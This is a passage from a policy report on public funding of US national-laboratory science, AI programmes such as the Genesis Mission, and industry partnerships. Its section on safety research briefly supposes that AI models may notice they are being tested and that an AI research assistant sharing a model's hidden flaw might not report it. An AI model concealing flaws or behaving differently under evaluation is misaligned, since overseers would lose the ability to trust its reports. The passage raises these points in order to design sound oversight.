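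The National Ignition Facility, also at Livermore, aims 192 laser beams at a tiny fuel pellet. In 1999 Energy Secretary Richardson learned that the project was far over budget, shortly after he had praised it for staying on budget. GAO blamed poor management at the laboratory and weak oversight by DOE. The facility opened about six years late. Its final cost of $3.5 billion includes some development work that the first estimate left out, so the real increase was somewhat less than threefold. In December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules, but the laser drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

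Congress kept paying for the laser largely because the weapons laboratories said they needed it to check their simulations. The collider had a good scientific purpose, but no agency needed its results by a particular date.

Private companies also have trouble keeping big, unfamiliar projects on time and within budget. Two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners built at the Vogtle nuclear plant were about seven years late, and their cost rose from $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Cost overruns are therefore a poor argument against public ownership in particular. But a project funded by annual appropriations risks losing its money for reasons unrelated to its progress, such as a general effort to cut the deficit.

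### Why the exascale programme went better

From 2016 to 2024, DOE spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project to write software for exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. It bought the computers under separate contracts. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the project, which kept close to its budget and schedule. In May 2022, Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first computer to pass the exascale mark in the official world ranking. Livermore's El Capitan overtook it in 2024.

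One machine, Argonne's Aurora, was years late. The laboratory had planned a smaller version for 2018, but Intel abandoned the chip it depended on, and the redesigned Aurora passed the exascale mark only in 2024. Intel took a charge of about $300 million at the end of 2021, which industry reporters linked to this contract, so the company paid for some of the delay. Under the usual laboratory contract, the government would have reimbursed the costs.

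The computers were easier to finance than the collider for several reasons. Their makers could sell similar chips to other customers, so DOE did not have to pay for all the development. DOE bought three machines for three laboratories and used two chip suppliers, so one failure could not end the programme. The science and weapons sides of the department both wanted the results. Unlike a half-finished collider, a supercomputer with half its cabinets is still useful because it can run programs. Scientists could also use the new software on older machines while they waited.

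A public AI laboratory would buy the same kind of equipment, so its managers could probably estimate the cost fairly well. But chips are a good investment only if they arrive on time. Unlike a tunnel, which is just as useful after a two-year delay, an AI computer that arrives two years late may already be out of date.

### What is the Genesis Mission?

President Trump began the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs it. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. The main tool is a platform that connects the laboratories' supercomputers, instruments, data and AI models, so that AI can suggest experiments, run some of them and learn from the results. Some of the work concerns weapons, but most of the published projects are in energy, biology, materials and physics.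 Genesis is mainly a programme to use AI in science, and was not set up to build rivals to the leading companies' general-purpose models.

The order provided no money, as *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) pointed out. DOE announced its first $320 million in awards two weeks later, including $30 million for an Argonne-led group that wants to build self-improving AI models for science and $40 million for the planned American Science Cloud. Some of the awards came from competitions that DOE had opened in 2024. The 2025 budget law had provided $150 million for AI models for science and given the NNSA another $115 million for AI.

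In March 2026 DOE offered another $293 million to teams from laboratories, universities and companies. According to slides from the DOE Office of Science, small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI could improve a piece of research, and larger teams get $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE says it chose 278 projects in July, 87 of them led by its own institutions. A further round, which included 12 large awards worth $159 million, brought the total to 297 by October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

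The White House also announced much larger commitments in July. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 federal agencies but gives no breakdown. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) lists some of the parts: over $250 million from DOE for the research awards, over $200 million from the Defense Department in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, and an estimated $100 million or more from NASA over several years. These add up to less than $2 billion. The largest item was not yet a firm commitment, because Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2027.

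The programme's new AI computers are Lux, which DOE is building at Oak Ridge with the chip company AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, which it is building at Argonne with Oracle and Nvidia. When DOE announced the Argonne machines in October 2025, it planned 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice. The companies pay part of the cost and share the use of the machines. Lux and Equinox were due in 2026.

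Gil has said he will judge progress by computing capacity, the size and quality of the datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists adopt them. These are reasonable measures, but they would not show whether science had become twice as productive. Energy Secretary Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery instead, which is closer to the stated goal but depends on much besides DOE.

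### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former Fermilab physicist, told Wright in June 2026 that Genesis was a "tax" on the rest of DOE's research. Wright replied that it took nothing away from the Office of Science, because AI tools help every field. In March, Adrian Cho had already reported for *Science* that all the physicists he spoke to expected their programmes to shrink to help pay for Genesis (*Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers*).

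The White House's budget request for fiscal 2027 explains some of this worry.

| | Fiscal 2026 law | White House request for 2027 | House committee's bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.525 billion |
| Biological and environmental research (part of the above) | $854 million | $396 million | $800 million |
| New AI and quantum office | – | $1.2 billion | Nothing |

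The budget request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion and given $1.2 billion to a new office for AI and quantum computing. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the total for all the offices under Gil at $8.38 billion, $116 million more than the year before. Judged by that total, the request looks like a transfer from ordinary research to AI.

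But Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reports that the administration wanted to take the $1.2 billion from money Congress had already set aside for hydrogen projects, not from the Office of Science. It would have paid for running Lux, Equinox and Solstice, upgrading the laboratories that house them, and some quantum computing. The administration had also asked for a similar cut to the Office of Science the year before, when it was not yet proposing the new office. The proposed cuts therefore seem to come partly from a wish to spend less on subjects such as climate research, whether or not Genesis needed the money.

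Congress has mostly refused the cuts. For fiscal 2026 it gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion, including reused infrastructure money, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*. The Senate Appropriations Committee called this a rejection of the president's proposed $1.1 billion cut. The House Appropriations Committee wants to add $125 million to that figure in 2027. Both chambers also rejected the $1.2 billion for the AI office. The Senate's draft would instead let DOE spend up to about $467.8 million on Genesis across three offices. According to AGU (2026), the association of Earth and space scientists, House appropriators said they supported Genesis but asked for more detail on its costs.

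The "tax" description is more plausible for the money that Congress did approve. Most of the early Genesis funding came from DOE's regular annual appropriations or from the laboratories' own discretionary research funds, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. Money from these sources that goes to Genesis projects cannot go to other work. The October awards include calculations in particle physics and software for running accelerators, so a physicist who uses AI may get the money back through Genesis, but a researcher whose work has little use for AI probably will not.

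The published budgets do not show how large the shift has been. *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026) lists $1.235 billion for particle physics in fiscal 2026, including $430.6 million for research. The slides describe the field's work for Genesis but do not show how much of the research money pays for it.

In an interview published on 20 November (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds. Three days later, Wilkinson quoted him as saying that Genesis was "limited by funding". He wants Congress to increase the budget rather than make scientists compete for the existing one. In June he had told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that Genesis also needed a bipartisan law in order to last.

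Such a law would help protect Genesis from a new president, but it would not guarantee money. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act authorised about $50 billion for the Office of Science over five years. Congress has since appropriated a little over $8 billion a year, which will leave the total several billion dollars short.

Other agencies may lose more than DOE. The White House asked for $4.0 billion for the NSF in 2027, down from about $8.8 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A new public AI laboratory would be asking for money under the same budget pressure, and other scientists might well oppose it, as some physicists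 outside particle physics opposed the collider.

### How large is the gap with one company?

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments cover many years, so they can't be compared directly with a yearly DOE budget. If Anthropic spends the money evenly, they come to $89.5 billion a year over ten years or $179 billion a year over five. The table divides both yearly figures by several measures of public spending. The Genesis figure is based on agencies spending the $5 billion over two years, which is probably faster than they will.

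| Public spending | Amount per year | Anthropic's commitments over ten years | Anthropic's commitments over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate's limit for Genesis at DOE, 2027 | $0.468 billion | 190 times as much | 380 times as much |
| White House request for the AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 75 times | 150 times |
| Federal commitments to Genesis | $2.5 billion | 36 times | 72 times |
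| Whole Office of Science, 2026 | $8.25 billion | 11 times | 22 times |

Commitments are also a less reliable measure than actual spending, since a company can renegotiate a contract or go bankrupt. According to its accounts, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so its operating costs for those three months were about $17.6 billion. That is more than twice what the Office of Science gets in a year. Much of the money paid for serving customers, which a public laboratory would not have to do, but the gap in research spending is still very large.

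The difference in chips is smaller, at least if Solstice is finished as planned. Equinox and Solstice would have 110,000 Blackwell chips in total. In late 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, and Amazon expected Anthropic to be using a million Amazon chips by the end of that year. At the low precision that AI developers often use, a Blackwell chip can do about 4.5 quadrillion calculations a second, the newest Google chip at the time about 4.6 quadrillion, and the Amazon chip about 1.3 quadrillion. The two Argonne machines would have roughly 500 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) and Anthropic up to 5,900, or about 12 times as much. This comparison uses deals from 2025, and most of the $895 billion is for computers that Anthropic has yet to receive.

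The government could afford to spend more. The White House asked for $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons activities in 2027, up $7.1 billion from the year before, and the House committee agreed to $22.1 billion. Congress pays on this scale when it believes that national security depends on the work and that no private company will do it. The case that no company will do the work is harder to make for AI, because companies are already spending their investors' money on it.

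Private funding is also risky. Anthropic has promised to spend about 13 times its current yearly revenue, and it would be in serious trouble if sales stopped growing. Congress could vote against funding a public laboratory, but the laboratory would not depend on sales to survive.

### Pay, hiring and clearances

Federal staff on the ordinary pay scale can earn at most a little under $200,000, but this limit does not apply to the laboratories' contractors. The law caps how much of each contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse, but that cap was about $670,000 in 2025, far above what laboratories usually pay a scientist. An experienced computer scientist at a national laboratory typically earns between $130,000 and $250,000.

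AI companies pay much more than government laboratories. Anthropic has commonly advertised research jobs at $300,000 to $600,000 a year, not counting shares. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few people are offered far more. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

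A laboratory contractor could legally close some of this pay gap. DOE would have to approve a much higher pay scale, and the laboratory would have to explain to its physicists, and probably to Congress, why an AI researcher earned three times as much as a physicist. These are serious political obstacles, but paying 50 leading researchers $600,000 each would cost only $30 million a year, about 6 per cent of the Senate's limit for Genesis.

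Some good researchers will accept lower pay for work they think matters. The UK AI Security Institute hired several people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, although its top salaries were around £145,000. It could offer them early access to unreleased models, influence over government policy and the freedom to work on safety without selling a product. A US laboratory could offer the same things if it had similar access. Stability would probably be harder to promise. AIP reported that Chris Fall resigned as head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2026, after three months. DOE's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations lost 85 per cent of its staff in 2025.

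Hiring is slower too. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job. Laboratory contractors can make an offer faster, but staff who need to see nuclear secrets must wait for a clearance. In 2024 and 2025, a typical top-secret clearance took about eight months. AI companies often release several new models in that time. The laboratories usually give new employees unclassified work while they wait. This arrangement suits AI better than bomb design because much AI research needs no secret information.

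A private company doing classified work would face the same wait for clearances and the same citizenship limits, because both result from secrecy. Normally only US citizens can hold a DOE clearance, so a laboratory that required one for every job would exclude a large share of the world's AI researchers. It would do better to require clearances only for people who handle model weights, nuclear or biological weapons information, or other real secrets.

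### Does a safety laboratory need to own frontier models?

The federal budget calendar supports critics who think government cannot keep up with industry in AI. In July 2026 the White House told agencies what to prioritise in their research budgets for fiscal 2028. That money cannot arrive before October 2027, about 15 months later, and will arrive in January 2028 if Congress is as late as it was for 2026. A company can rent computers within weeks if a supplier has them. A public laboratory trying to build the best model in the world would need a budget many times larger than DOE has ever had for AI, and authority to spend it much faster.

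People usually reply that safety research depends more on access to frontier models than on owning them, which is largely true but varies with the research. Someone testing whether a model will help make a biological weapon needs to question it, preferably with its safety filters turned off. Someone studying what happens inside the model needs the weights, or very detailed access to the company's computers. Both kinds of work use far less computing power than training the model. A thousand chips can run many copies of a large model, and Equinox is supposed to have 10,000.

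Access works less well for research on training itself. To find out whether a particular reward makes models deceive people, a laboratory would need to train the same model several times with different rewards and compare the results. A company may not want to lend its training system for this, and no outsider could afford several full frontier training runs.

A public laboratory could still do useful experiments on models that are a year or two behind. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI needed about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI needed about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. At the precision usually used for training, a Blackwell chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of the maximum. Equinox's 10,000 chips would therefore need about 26 days to repeat the GPT-4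 run:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.2 million seconds

Solstice, with 100,000 chips, would need about 64 days to train Grok 4. These estimates leave out failed runs and data preparation, and they assume the AI laboratory has the whole machine, although hundreds of other projects and the companies themselves will want to use it. But they suggest that DOE's planned computers are powerful enough for serious safety research on fairly recent models.

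Findings from older models may not apply to the newest ones, which could be better at noticing that someone is testing them. A laboratory would therefore want to repeat its most important experiments on current models, which would require the companies' cooperation. Companies might limit access to protect their methods, avoid delaying a product, or keep an embarrassing result private. A laboratory that depends on their goodwill could lose its access just after publishing something critical.

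A legal right to examine models would solve this problem, and so would a contract that requires a company to provide access in return for something valuable, such as government business or secure buildings. Owning a large computer would not solve it, but the laboratory would still need enough computers and skilled staff to use the access well. Otherwise it would have to rely on the company to run the tests and explain the results.

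### Could AI do some of the staff's work?

AI systems can now write most of the code for an experiment, run it and analyse the results. Genesis is relying on this. Its platform includes software for managing groups of AI agents, and one of the Argonne-led teams works on AI that improves itself. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that AI was speeding up some calculations by 100 to 10,000 times. Those figures probably describe AI replacing slow simulations, and research as a whole has not sped up nearly that much. But a smaller gain would still help an institution that struggles to hire.

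A laboratory with 50 excellent researchers using AI agents might do work that used to require several hundred, so it would matter less that most engineers preferred to work for a company. The laboratory could also afford to pay those 50 people well, since salaries would be a small part of its budget. AI agents do not need background investigations, but officials would have to approve them before they could run on a classified network, and approval can be slow.

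However, the agents need computers, so using them to make up for a shortage of staff would increase the laboratory's need for chips, and the government is further behind in chips than in staff. Companies can also use their newest models for their own research before anyone else gets them. If AI speeds up research in proportion to the quality of the model and the number of copies running, Anthropic or OpenAI will gain more from it than a public laboratory, which would get more done than before but still fall further behind in building models.

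The companies' growing lead matters less for testing, as long as the laboratory can finish its work before each model is in wide use. A more awkward problem is that the best AI research assistant available may come from the company whose model is being tested, and an assistant with the same hidden flaw might not report it. Giving the same task to models from several developers and having people check a sample of the work would catch some of these failures, but models trained on similar data in similar ways may still miss the same flaws. People would have to decide what to test, when to distrust a reassuring result and whether to tell a powerful company that its model is unsafe. The researchers needed for these decisions would be the hardest for the laboratory to recruit.

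## How did inventions move between the laboratories and industry?

Before 1980 the government kept most of what the laboratories invented. A company could usually get a licence to use an invention, but so could its competitors. As a result, it had little reason to spend money turning the invention into a product. Congress changed this in the 1980s, and the laboratories signed thousands of agreements with companies. One of these agreements helped produce the machines that print today's AI chips, and only a Dutch company makes those machines. In AI, technology now moves mostly from companies to the laboratories.

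### Who should own a publicly funded invention?

*Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) traces the argument over exclusive rights to government-funded inventions to two government reports from the 1940s. In 1945, a commission on wartime patents warned that "what is available for exploitation by everyone is undertaken by no one". Two years later, the Justice Department objected that taxpayers should not fund an invention and then pay a monopolist to use it. Federal policy swung between these views for the next 30 years.

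Two 1980 laws favoured the first view. The Stevenson-Wydler Act made passing technology to industry part of every federal laboratory's job, and required the major laboratories to open an office for this. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities and non-profit organisations keep the patents on inventions they made with federal money, and let laboratories run by federal employees grant exclusive licences. A 1984 amendment extended much of Bayh-Dole to contractor-run laboratories. But even the University of California, which ran Livermore, still had to ask DOE for the rights to each invention.

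The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share research and agree on who owns the results. At first, only laboratories run by federal employees could sign CRADAs, which excluded nearly all of DOE's laboratories. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 allowed contractor-run laboratories to sign them too.

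### How a CRADA works

To set up a cooperative research and development agreement, the laboratory and the company first write a joint statement of the work, which must fit the laboratory's mission. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) reports that DOE had 90 days to review the statement, or 30 for a small business, and another 30 days to review the agreement. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and services. The company can also pay the laboratory, but the laboratory cannot pay the company.

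The laboratory and its partner settle who will own any inventions before the research starts. Usually each side owns what its own staff invent and gives the other a licence. The government always keeps a free licence for its own needs. It also keeps "march-in rights", which allow DOE to make the owner license the invention to others in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to health or safety. In choosing partners, laboratories must favour small businesses and companies that promise to manufacture in the United States. Foreign companies can take part, but the laboratory has to consider whether their governments offer American companies similar opportunities.

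DOE was slow to use the new law, taking over a year to write its rules and change the laboratories' contracts. In 1993, GAO's *Technology Transfer* contrasted DOE's centralised approvals with the approach of the Army and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which let their laboratories sign CRADAs with little supervision from headquarters. All three were public bodies, so DOE's delays came from how it managed its laboratories rather than from public ownership.

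Public ownership made it harder for laboratories to choose partners. A private company can license its invention to anyone it likes, but a national laboratory has to advertise the opportunity and show that it is not favouring any company. In 1998 Livermore and a small Alabama company held competing patents on low-power radar. Before the Patent Office had held its hearing, an Alabama congressman asked three committees to investigate the laboratory. To avoid such disputes, Livermore often encouraged companies to accept non-exclusive licences, although these were worth less to the companies.

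### Why did the number of partnerships fall?

In the early 1990s Congress gave DOE money specifically for partnerships. The largest fund, for the weapons laboratories, grew from $19 million in fiscal 1991 to a peak of $214 million in the middle of the decade. It had disappeared by 2001. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002) counted the agreements in force at the 12 laboratories that worked most with industry:

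| Type of agreement | Fiscal 1992 | Fiscal 1996 | Fiscal 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADAs | 194 | 1,111 | 606 |
| Research that an outside customer pays for in full | 350 | 604 | 1,527 |
| Technology licences | 189 | 808 | 1,720 |
| Use of laboratory facilities | 252 | 859 | 2,018 |

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, and some of them called the partnerships corporate welfare. The American Institute of Physics' *Galvin Panel Suggests Rescuing Labs from DOE Mismanagement and Excesses* (1995) reported that the Galvin task force called the partnerships "unfocused" and thought the laboratories had few technologies that industry needed. Energy Secretary O'Leary said this was the only part of the task force's report she disagreed with. But officials at Livermore, which had carried out almost 200 mostly small projects with companies, also felt that so many partnerships were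 distracting staff from their main work.

Many CRADAs were evidently worth having only while Congress was paying for them. After the special funds ended, laboratory managers could still pay for CRADAs from their ordinary research budgets, but most did not. At Oak Ridge, the number of CRADAs fell from 256 to 79 in one year. Some companies also abandoned projects when they learned they would have to pay the laboratory's costs as well as their own.

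Companies were more willing to pay for work they controlled. A customer that pays the full cost usually owns the resulting inventions. GAO noted that such work benefits the laboratory less, because laboratory scientists rarely collaborate closely with the customer's scientists and the laboratory normally gets no rights to the results.

These counts don't measure how much good the inventions did. Route Fifty's *DOE cannot quantify research lab gains* (2009) reported that, nearly 30 years after the first laws, GAO concluded that DOE "cannot determine its laboratories' effectiveness" in passing on technology. The department had no overall goals and no reliable data. Laboratories also had too little freedom to negotiate terms, according to GAO (2009). The laboratories have had successes, such as a lithium-ion battery from Argonne that some hybrid and electric cars now use (GAO 2021), but a list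 of successes doesn't show how many useful inventions never left the laboratories.

### Did the new laws lead to more useful inventions?

Jaffe and Lerner tried to measure the effect of the laws on 23 DOE research centres between 1977 and 1997. They used contract numbers and inventors' addresses to match 3,185 of the 6,479 patents in a DOE database to particular laboratories, and found another 1,771 that came from unspecified DOE laboratories. To judge quality, they counted how often later patents cited each one, since inventors have to cite the earlier work they build on. They compared each laboratory's patents with all patents in the same technical fields, so that a general boom in electronics, for example, would not look like an improvement at Sandia.

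The laboratories' successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to over 450 in 1993, while their inflation-adjusted research spending fell. Jaffe and Lerner used a statistical model to compare each laboratory's output before and after 1987, when DOE began to take the laws seriously, and put the increase at about 50 per cent. (Their coefficient is 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which implies about 67 per cent.) By 1993 the laboratories were producing about as many patents per research dollar as universities.

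Universities also patented more after 1980, but other inventors cited their new patents much less than their old ones. The laboratories' average number of citations per patent did not fall, which suggests that they were not simply patenting trivial ideas they would once have ignored. However, each laboratory's patents tended to get fewer citations in years when it filed more of them.

Jaffe and Lerner also found that laboratories run by universities had almost twice as many patents as similar laboratories run by other contractors. Laboratories that concentrated on fewer technical fields also had more patents, and those that had spread out most between the early and later years did worse. But laboratories rarely changed their type of operator, so the study could not separate the operator's effect from that of location, history or staff. Both results lost statistical significance in a more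 careful test, and the more focused laboratories tended to sign fewer CRADAs. The study also measured focus by the variety of a laboratory's patents, which is not quite the same as having a clear mission. Its evidence that the laws increased patenting is much stronger than its evidence for any particular kind of operator.

At the Idaho laboratory, DOE tried paying the operator to commercialise inventions. In 1994 a group led by Lockheed gave up several million dollars in fees in return for 20 to 35 per cent of the laboratory's licensing income. The group hired salespeople from industry, and one of its members promised a $10 million fund for new businesses. The laboratory produced no start-ups in fiscal 1992 and ten in 1996. But by late 1997 Lockheed had earned only about $130,000 from licences. The next year DOE praised Lockheed's work on technology transfer but put the contract up for competition,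 citing worker safety and a clean-up project that Lockheed had failed to carry out at the agreed price.

Lockheed licensed more inventions when its contract rewarded licensing, so a public AI laboratory whose operator earned royalties would probably produce more inventions that could be sold. The laboratory might then neglect safety research, which rarely earns royalties, although there is no evidence that licensing distracted Lockheed from safety.

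### The machine that prints AI chips

To make a chip, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. By the 1980s engineers knew that the wavelengths they used would eventually be too long, and a few researchers proposed extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

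The idea of extreme ultraviolet lithography came partly from Japan. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) recounts that Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early images in 1986 to an audience that hardly believed him. That year American reviewers also rejected a proposal from Bell Labs. Researchers in Livermore's laser fusion programme took up Kinoshita's work and proposed a complete system in 1988. Livermore was good at reflective coatings and Sandia at producing the light, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*.

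DOE stopped funding research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the mid-1990s as part of wider budget cuts. Intel paid to keep the team together, and in 1997 it formed a consortium, EUV LLC, with Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices. The consortium signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, which worked as one "virtual" laboratory so that the companies could negotiate with all three at once. Intel announced that the group would invest $250 million over three years, the largest private investment in a DOE research project. The companies paid all the laboratories' costs for the project. In return, they got the work of over 100 researchers and the rights to the resulting inventions, which DOE could still use for defence free of charge.

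The consortium did not make lithography machines, so it needed a manufacturer. Nikon and Canon of Japan together had 79 per cent of the market, ASML of the Netherlands had 10 per cent, and the American companies combined had less than 10 per cent. When the consortium began negotiating with Nikon, critics objected that taxpayers' research would help a foreign competitor put the American manufacturers out of business. Schacht and McLoughlin record the reply that the consortium's companies were paying for the work and should be able to choose the best supplier. The government still kept the Japanese companies out.

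It let ASML join in 1999. ASML promised to build an American factory as large as its Dutch one, buy 55 per cent of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, and share its own European research. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American manufacturer of lithography machines. The US government approved the sale on condition that ASML give up a subsidiary that made advanced optics.

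The consortium built a working prototype and closed in 2004, but a machine reliable enough for factories took much longer. The light was too weak, and the masks had defects. Canon and then Nikon gave up on EUV. ASML was short of cash by 2012, so Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to invest $6 billion in it. ASML then bought Cymer, a Californian company that was developing the light source, for $2.5 billion. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. ASML is still the only supplier, and a machine can cost $350 million.

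### Was it a failure?

The partnership failed if its aim was to keep an American lithography industry. ASML has large sites in Connecticut and California, but it assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands. Intel had paid more than any other chipmaker, but it began selling EUV-made chips about four years after TSMC and Samsung.

The American manufacturers were already small in 1997, however, and the laboratories had developed only part of the technology. ASML and its customers later spent far more than the $250 million. Intel's money probably kept the laboratory team from breaking up, but the team's patents would have been of little use without a competent manufacturer. American companies such as Nvidia, which now design most of the world's leading AI chips, depend on factories that use these machines. The United States also persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling the machines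 to China, which it could hardly have done if the only supplier were Chinese.

Excluding Japan may have been the more harmful decision. A former head of the consortium later wrote that the exclusion prevented real competition among suppliers, and the industry now relies on one company. *National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis 2000) argues that the agreement was better designed than earlier CRADAs but still showed how hard it is to pursue political and economic goals together. Congress wanted American jobs, but the laboratories could help only with Intel's goal of a working machine.

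The government now plans to pay to regain part of the technology. In December 2025 the Commerce Department announced a preliminary plan to put $150 million into xLight, an American start-up backed by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger. xLight wants to supply a better light source for ASML's machines, according to insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025).

### In AI the companies supply the laboratories

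Intel went to the laboratories for experts it could not find elsewhere. In AI, companies have most of the experts as well as the money. OpenAI's January 2025 agreement with Los Alamos also covered scientists at Livermore and Sandia. That July, Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 staff. In December, DOE signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to support the Genesis Mission.

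The companies' contributions then grew much larger. In October 2026, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE had set up that February to organise work with outside partners. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight companies, which include Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million. The total is about five times what the Senate's draft budget would let DOE spend on Genesis in 2027. But the value of the credits depends on the prices the companies charge, and the laboratories can't use them to hire anyone.

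In return, the laboratories offer companies difficult scientific problems, decades of experimental data and expert users who notice when a model is wrong. A company can use these to improve its product. An ordinary CRADA deals with inventions, but an AI agreement also has to settle whether the company may train on the laboratory's data and questions, and who owns a model that combines the company's weights with the laboratory's data.

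### Would a public laboratory become too dependent?

In the Manhattan Project, the government hired the scientists, set the goals and controlled the patents. In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, the commentator Zhang Zhipeng (2025) argues that under Genesis the United States has gone from owner to "mere tenant", buying services it neither controls nor understands. He points out that the president's order told DOE to look for resources from industry.

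The national laboratories relied on companies long before AI. DuPont and other companies ran much of the Manhattan Project, and the laboratories have bought computers from private suppliers for decades. They also employ many people who understand AI well. But renting a model is riskier than buying a computer. A laboratory can keep using a computer after its manufacturer stops supporting it, as long as it can find spare parts. A company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts, and scientists may then be unable to repeat their experiments. Free credits add to the risk, because staff will build their work around one company's tools and have to start paying when the credits run out.

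Traficonte's *Government Research* (2025) makes a broader case for research that the government does itself. He thinks such research is best suited to risky projects that need large teams from several fields and many years of steady funding, and that it also gives the state its own expertise and can spread the gains more fairly. One of his examples is the Moderna COVID-19 vaccine. Government scientists designed a crucial part of it, and Moderna supplied the delivery method. The government could contribute as an equal because it had kept a strong vaccine team for 20 years. An AI laboratory that only used other people's models would gradually lose the ability to judge them.

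The argument for partnership is mainly practical. DOE can't afford to match the companies' models, and its scientists would have worse tools without them. The EUV project also suggests that private money can sustain public research after Congress stops funding it. A laboratory that uses AI to study batteries or proteins should therefore accept the companies' help, but use at least two suppliers and store its data in a form it can move between them. It should also ask for the right to keep using the same version of a model until an important experiment is finished.

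A laboratory that tests models for danger, however, should not take gifts from the companies it examines, because its director would know that the laboratory could lose its computers after a harsh report. Congress could pay for the testing directly or charge every developer a compulsory fee.

### What should a public AI institution give away?

The patent commission of 1945 was right about inventions like EUV lithography, because nobody would have spent billions of dollars finishing that machine if competitors could have copied it freely. Most AI safety methods are different. It often takes a developer only weeks to start using a new way to detect deception or monitor an agent, and the public is safer if every developer uses it. A public laboratory should therefore publish such methods or license them to everyone for free. It should do the same with its test procedures and the software that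 runs them, so that companies can check their models before the government does.

Test questions and attack tools are exceptions, as they are for publication in general. Methods that mainly make models more capable are a harder case. The laboratory could license them to selected companies, but it would then have to choose between competitors, as Livermore did. It might do better to develop them only if its safety work requires them.

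The standard CRADA would need several changes for AI research. Its clauses on export controls, confidential information and review before publication are useful for dangerous material. But the law lets the parties keep results confidential for up to five years, far longer than most AI models stay in use. The government's free licence covers only its own needs, so it would not let a laboratory share one company's safety method with competitors. March-in rights might allow this, but DOE can use them only in exceptional cases. An AI agreement should give the laboratory the right from the start to share any serious safety finding with all developers within weeks, whoever made it. The preference for American manufacturing would have little effect, since a company can copy software to another country in minutes.

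## When one agency both built and policed a dangerous technology, did safety hold?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. The agency paid for reactor research, supplied the fuel and encouraged utilities to build plants, then decided whether those plants were safe enough to license. Its safety officials sometimes stopped a risky project. But the AEC also withheld an alarming accident study, and several laboratory scientists who raised safety problems lost their funding or their jobs.

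### Earthquakes and reactor sites

*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes both sides of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Walker was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, but he writes that the NRC did not interfere with his conclusions.

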